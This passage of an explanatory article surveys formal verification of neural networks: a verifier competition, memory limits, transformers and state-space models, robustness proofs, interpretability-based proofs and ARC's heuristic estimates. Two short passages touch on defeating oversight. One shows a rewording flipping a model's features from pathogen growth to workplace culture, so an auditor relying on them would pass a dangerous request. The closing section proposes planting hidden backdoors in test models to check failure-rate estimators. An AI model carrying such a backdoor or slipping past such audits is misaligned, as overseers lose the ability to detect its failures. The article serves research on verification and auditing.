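
VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, a large increase since 2017. But the VGG16 problems date from 2022, and nobody has added a larger network to the competition since. Language models have grown much larger over the same period, so proofs are falling behind in the size of network they cover.

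Memory is one practical limit, because standard tools need a network's parameters and the coefficients of its bounds to fit on a single GPU (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The paper adapts two techniques that AI companies use to spread training across many GPUs. This makes room for larger networks but does not reduce the number of cases.

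Proofs also have to keep up with how often networks change. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that a company has to verify a model only once, unless the model changes. AI companies often replace their models within months, so a proof that takes a year would arrive too late.

### Verifiers make mistakes too

Claude Code wrote the tool that came second, Vibecheck, over two months for researchers at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN in the main part, with no wrong answers. AI can therefore speed up the writing of verifiers, as it has sped up proofs about software.

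But these verifiers are large programs, and most users have to trust them when they report that a property holds. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answers either. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it. If every tool misses a violation, a false proof goes unnoticed. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns, yet eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Some of these wrong answers were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs.

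Many verifiers also model a network's arithmetic as exact, but a network running on a computer rounds its results, so an output proved to be just within a limit can fall outside it.

Verifiers could partly remedy both problems by writing out their proofs for a small, separate program to check, as Lean does for mathematics. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

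### Networks that are easier to check

Size is only one of the things that make a network hard to verify. Another set of competition problems uses networks rewritten to have more ReLUs that could be either on or off, while calculating exactly the same outputs. This makes proofs harder without making the networks more capable. PyRAT solved 94 of these 120 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

Developers can instead train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. When the guarantee had to cover changes of up to 2 in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, one of Kaulen's networks labelled 83.5% correctly and provably kept the right label for 66.0%.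 When it had to cover changes of up to 8, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly and provably kept the right label for 35.5%.

Even for these networks, about 5% of Kaulen's 60,000 checks ran out of time, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each picture. Training networks for proof helps, but a company that relied on it would currently have to sell a much less capable product.

### Transformers and language models

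Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify than a plain ReLU network. Its attention mechanism calculates how much each part of the input matters to each other part by multiplying values that all depend on the input. Intervals give loose bounds on such products. If x is between −1 and 1, x times x cannot be negative, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gives a lower bound of −1. Knowing which ReLUs are on does not solve this problem, because a product of two changing values is not linear.

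The two vision transformers in the table have only two and three layers, and they label only about 60% of test images correctly. Their designers had already replaced one component with another that is easier to verify. The winner still proved only 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each.

Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. The problem set's designers had removed most images for which they could find a violation, so a program that printed "safe" every time would probably have scored 200 too. ACT's answers may be correct, but it received penalties for ten answers to other problems, so its score is weak evidence.

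These methods are still far from handling current language models. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16. Yet Ladner and Althoff (2026) say in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so they checked one layer at a time, using ranges of values they had estimated from sample sentences.

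To turn such results into a proof about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every output one layer can produce lies within the range they checked for the next. For one layer, that range was about five times too small. They suggest giving the verifier more time, widening the ranges or retraining parts of the model, but they have not yet combined these into a proof.

Long texts also make verification harder. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied state-space models, an alternative to transformers that condenses everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. They note that existing verifiers for these models need more computation as the input gets longer. A verifier can carry intervals through the memory with the same amount of computation for each word, but the intervals may become too wide to be useful.

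In one of their examples, the memory consists of two numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper. Each step rotates the point by 45 degrees around the centre and reduces its distance from the centre by 15%. Intervals for the two numbers form a box with horizontal and vertical sides, and a larger box of this kind is needed to contain the rotated one. The box therefore grows by about 20% at each step even though the real values shrink. After 50 steps, it extends about 23,000 times as far as the largest allowed change to a single input, while the real point never moves more than five times that change.

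Xie and Alanwar show that this does not happen in some models whose memory never rotates. They derived guarantees for these models that cover a passage repeated any number of times, and the computation required does not depend on the number of repetitions. On one task, small models of one such type kept these guarantees and were more than 80% accurate. Mamba, a better-known state-space model, fell below 78% in two of three training runs. The time covered by a guarantee can therefore grow without limit if designers choose the right kind of network, but so far only for small models and simple tasks.

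### What a proof about one picture covers

Most of these proofs show that small changes to an input do not change the output, a property called robustness. Suppose a verifier proves that a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship keeps its label if every colour value changes by at most 1. The picture has 3,072 values, and each can go up, go down or stay the same, so the proof covers 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. No tester could try them all, but the proof rules out every attack within the limit.

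But all the pictures the proof covers look the same to a person. It doesn't cover the next picture of a ship, or this ship in fog. In one set of competition problems, the task is to check whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object after its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than the camera moves when the robot drives across a room.

Robustness proofs about language have similar limits. In one set of problems, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A verifier checks that every point in a box around a sentence and its known paraphrases gets the same label. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 418 of these properties and showed that 662 were false. A successful proof covers only the small network.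 Nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, so a new paraphrase can fall outside the box.

The results closest to safety involve much smaller networks. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Another set of problems concerns controllers whose surroundings can be described with two to six numbers. The verifier has to show that a controller starting in any safe state remains in one. This is the same induction as in the battery proof, but it must also account for a neural network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and disproving six.

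Researchers have proved narrow properties of large networks and broad properties of small ones, but an AI agent would need a proof of a broad property of a very large network. The proof would have to cover every text the agent might read, every sequence of actions it might take, and the effects of those actions on the world. It would also need a definition of harm. Dolcetti and colleagues add that most research verifies a model by itself, although a system's safety also depends on how the model interacts with its data and tools.

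Engineers can avoid some of this by putting a small verified component around a large network, as with the warehouse robot's brakes. They need a proof about the large network itself when no small component can detect the harm.

### Understanding the network first

The tiny network has a very short proof once you notice that it calculates a distance. Suppose a larger network calculates 30 such distances and then combines them. A verifier that doesn't recognise the distances and splits each one into two cases could face 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. A person who recognises them can prove in one line each that they lie between 0 and 1, and then has to check only the later layers.

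In a 2024 paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to write short proofs of how well neural networks perform. They used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. There are 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the simplest proof runs the network on all of them.

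These networks mostly work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most. A proof can therefore group lists that share the same largest number, the same last number and the same number most likely to draw attention away from the largest. This gives at most 64³ groups, or about 262,000, and the proof has to check only the worst case in each.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving a lower limit on the networks' accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter limits. The main obstacle was that a real network follows its mechanism only approximately, and a proof has to assume that all the small deviations add up in the worst way.

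Also in 2024, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The networks in both studies were small enough to test on every input, so the shorter proofs saved time but did not yet establish anything that checking every input could not.

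More recent work covers language models, but its guarantees are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to extend a finding about one sentence to a range of similar sentences, in models such as GPT-2 and the much smaller BERT-tiny. The method could not distinguish two of BERT-tiny's attention components when it represented this range as a plain box around each sentence, but it could when it used a shape fitted to actual paraphrases.

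*BlockCert* (2025) covers a larger model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters in 22 blocks. The method replaces blocks with simpler copies and adds up the errors. If the copy of block i is wrong by at most εᵢ, and each later block j enlarges a difference by a factor of at most Lⱼ, then

total error ≤ the sum, over all blocks i, of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ for every later block j).

Suppose each copy is wrong by at most 0.01. The total error is at most 0.22 if no block enlarges differences, but if each block can double them, the limit is about 42,000, which is useless. The researchers could not prove that the enlargement factors stay small for all inputs, so they assumed that they do and don't claim a guarantee for every input.

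An explanation can also be wrong. Ladner and Althoff studied the simplified networks that researchers often use to read a language model's "features", internal signals that people can label. In one example, a sentence activated features about growing a pathogen, but after a small change of wording it activated features about workplace culture instead. An auditor who relied on these features would have let a dangerous request through.

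Retraining GPT-2's simplified networks to be easier to verify cut the largest provable error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. Part of the problem was that GPT-2 itself was not robust, so no verifier could have proved that it was. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

### Estimates in place of proofs

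The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wants to use arguments that are less certain than proofs but could cover much larger networks. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a "heuristic argument", which makes an estimate by treating quantities as unrelated, then corrects it when somebody points out a connection.

Suppose the tiny network's inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. An estimator that accounts for how each ReLU behaves, but treats the two as independent, puts the chance of an output above 1.5 at 1 in 384. Adding the fact that the ReLUs are never both on lowers the estimate to zero, which is correct.

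The first estimate was too cautious, but it could as easily have been too optimistic. If both ReLUs had calculated x₁ − x₂, the true chance would have been 1 in 32, and the same estimate would have been 12 times too low. Unlike a proof, which either succeeds or gives no answer, a heuristic argument always gives an answer, which can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important connection.

Estimating a failure rate from a network's parameters could still be very useful when failures are rare. Confirming a rate of one in ten billion by testing takes about 30 billion tests, but an estimate from the parameters might not require observing a single failure. Such an estimate would also be useful if a complete proof turned out to be too long for any computer to store.

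ARC's results so far involve small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to predict how often small transformers would choose particular unlikely words, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The best methods searched for inputs that led to the word, then corrected for the bias this introduced. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values, which are closer to ARC's idea, did less well, though still better than testing random inputs. A single word is much easier to define than a harmful action, so even good estimates would not close the specification gap.

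In 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge to researchers who want to explain networks completely. That limit is about a tenth the size of an ACAS Xu network, which verifiers can check in seconds. Heuristic arguments might eventually scale better than proofs, but they are currently behind proofs.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier estimates of the probability of rare behaviour come with no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes a method that provides one. This guarantee is weaker than a proof about every input, but it would at least tell people how much to trust the estimate.

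### What would show that the gap is closing

A higher score in next year's competition would be weak evidence that proofs are keeping pace with network size, because tools can improve on old problems without handling larger networks. A better test would measure how long it takes to verify one broad property on one task for networks of one million, ten million, 100 million and one billion parameters. Companies could expand their proofs along with their models if a network ten times larger took about ten times as long to verify, but not if it took a thousand times as long.

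For language models, researchers could start with a property that is easy to state but hard to enforce with a simple filter. For example, a bank might want its model to make the same loan recommendation whatever the applicant's name is. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot enforce this, because the property compares two answers. The competition's new specification language can already express properties that compare several runs of a network. A proof that covered every application of up to 500 words, for a model that banks would want to use, would be a major advance on anything in the competition.

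Proofs based on interpretability would have to work for models with too many inputs to check one by one. An AI system could search for the explanation, and a small program could check the resulting proof. The guaranteed accuracy would need to be close to the accuracy measured in tests. If a model is right 99% of the time but the proof guarantees only 30%, the explanation misses most of what the model does. The method should also work on the next, larger model without people having to start again.

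Researchers could test heuristic arguments by publishing their estimates in advance. They might estimate failure rates of around one in a million for a hundred new models, then run enough tests to find the true rates. Some of the models should contain hidden backdoors, because a backdoor is the kind of connection an estimator could miss. If the estimates were right even for those models, people would have some reason to trust the method on failures too rare to test.
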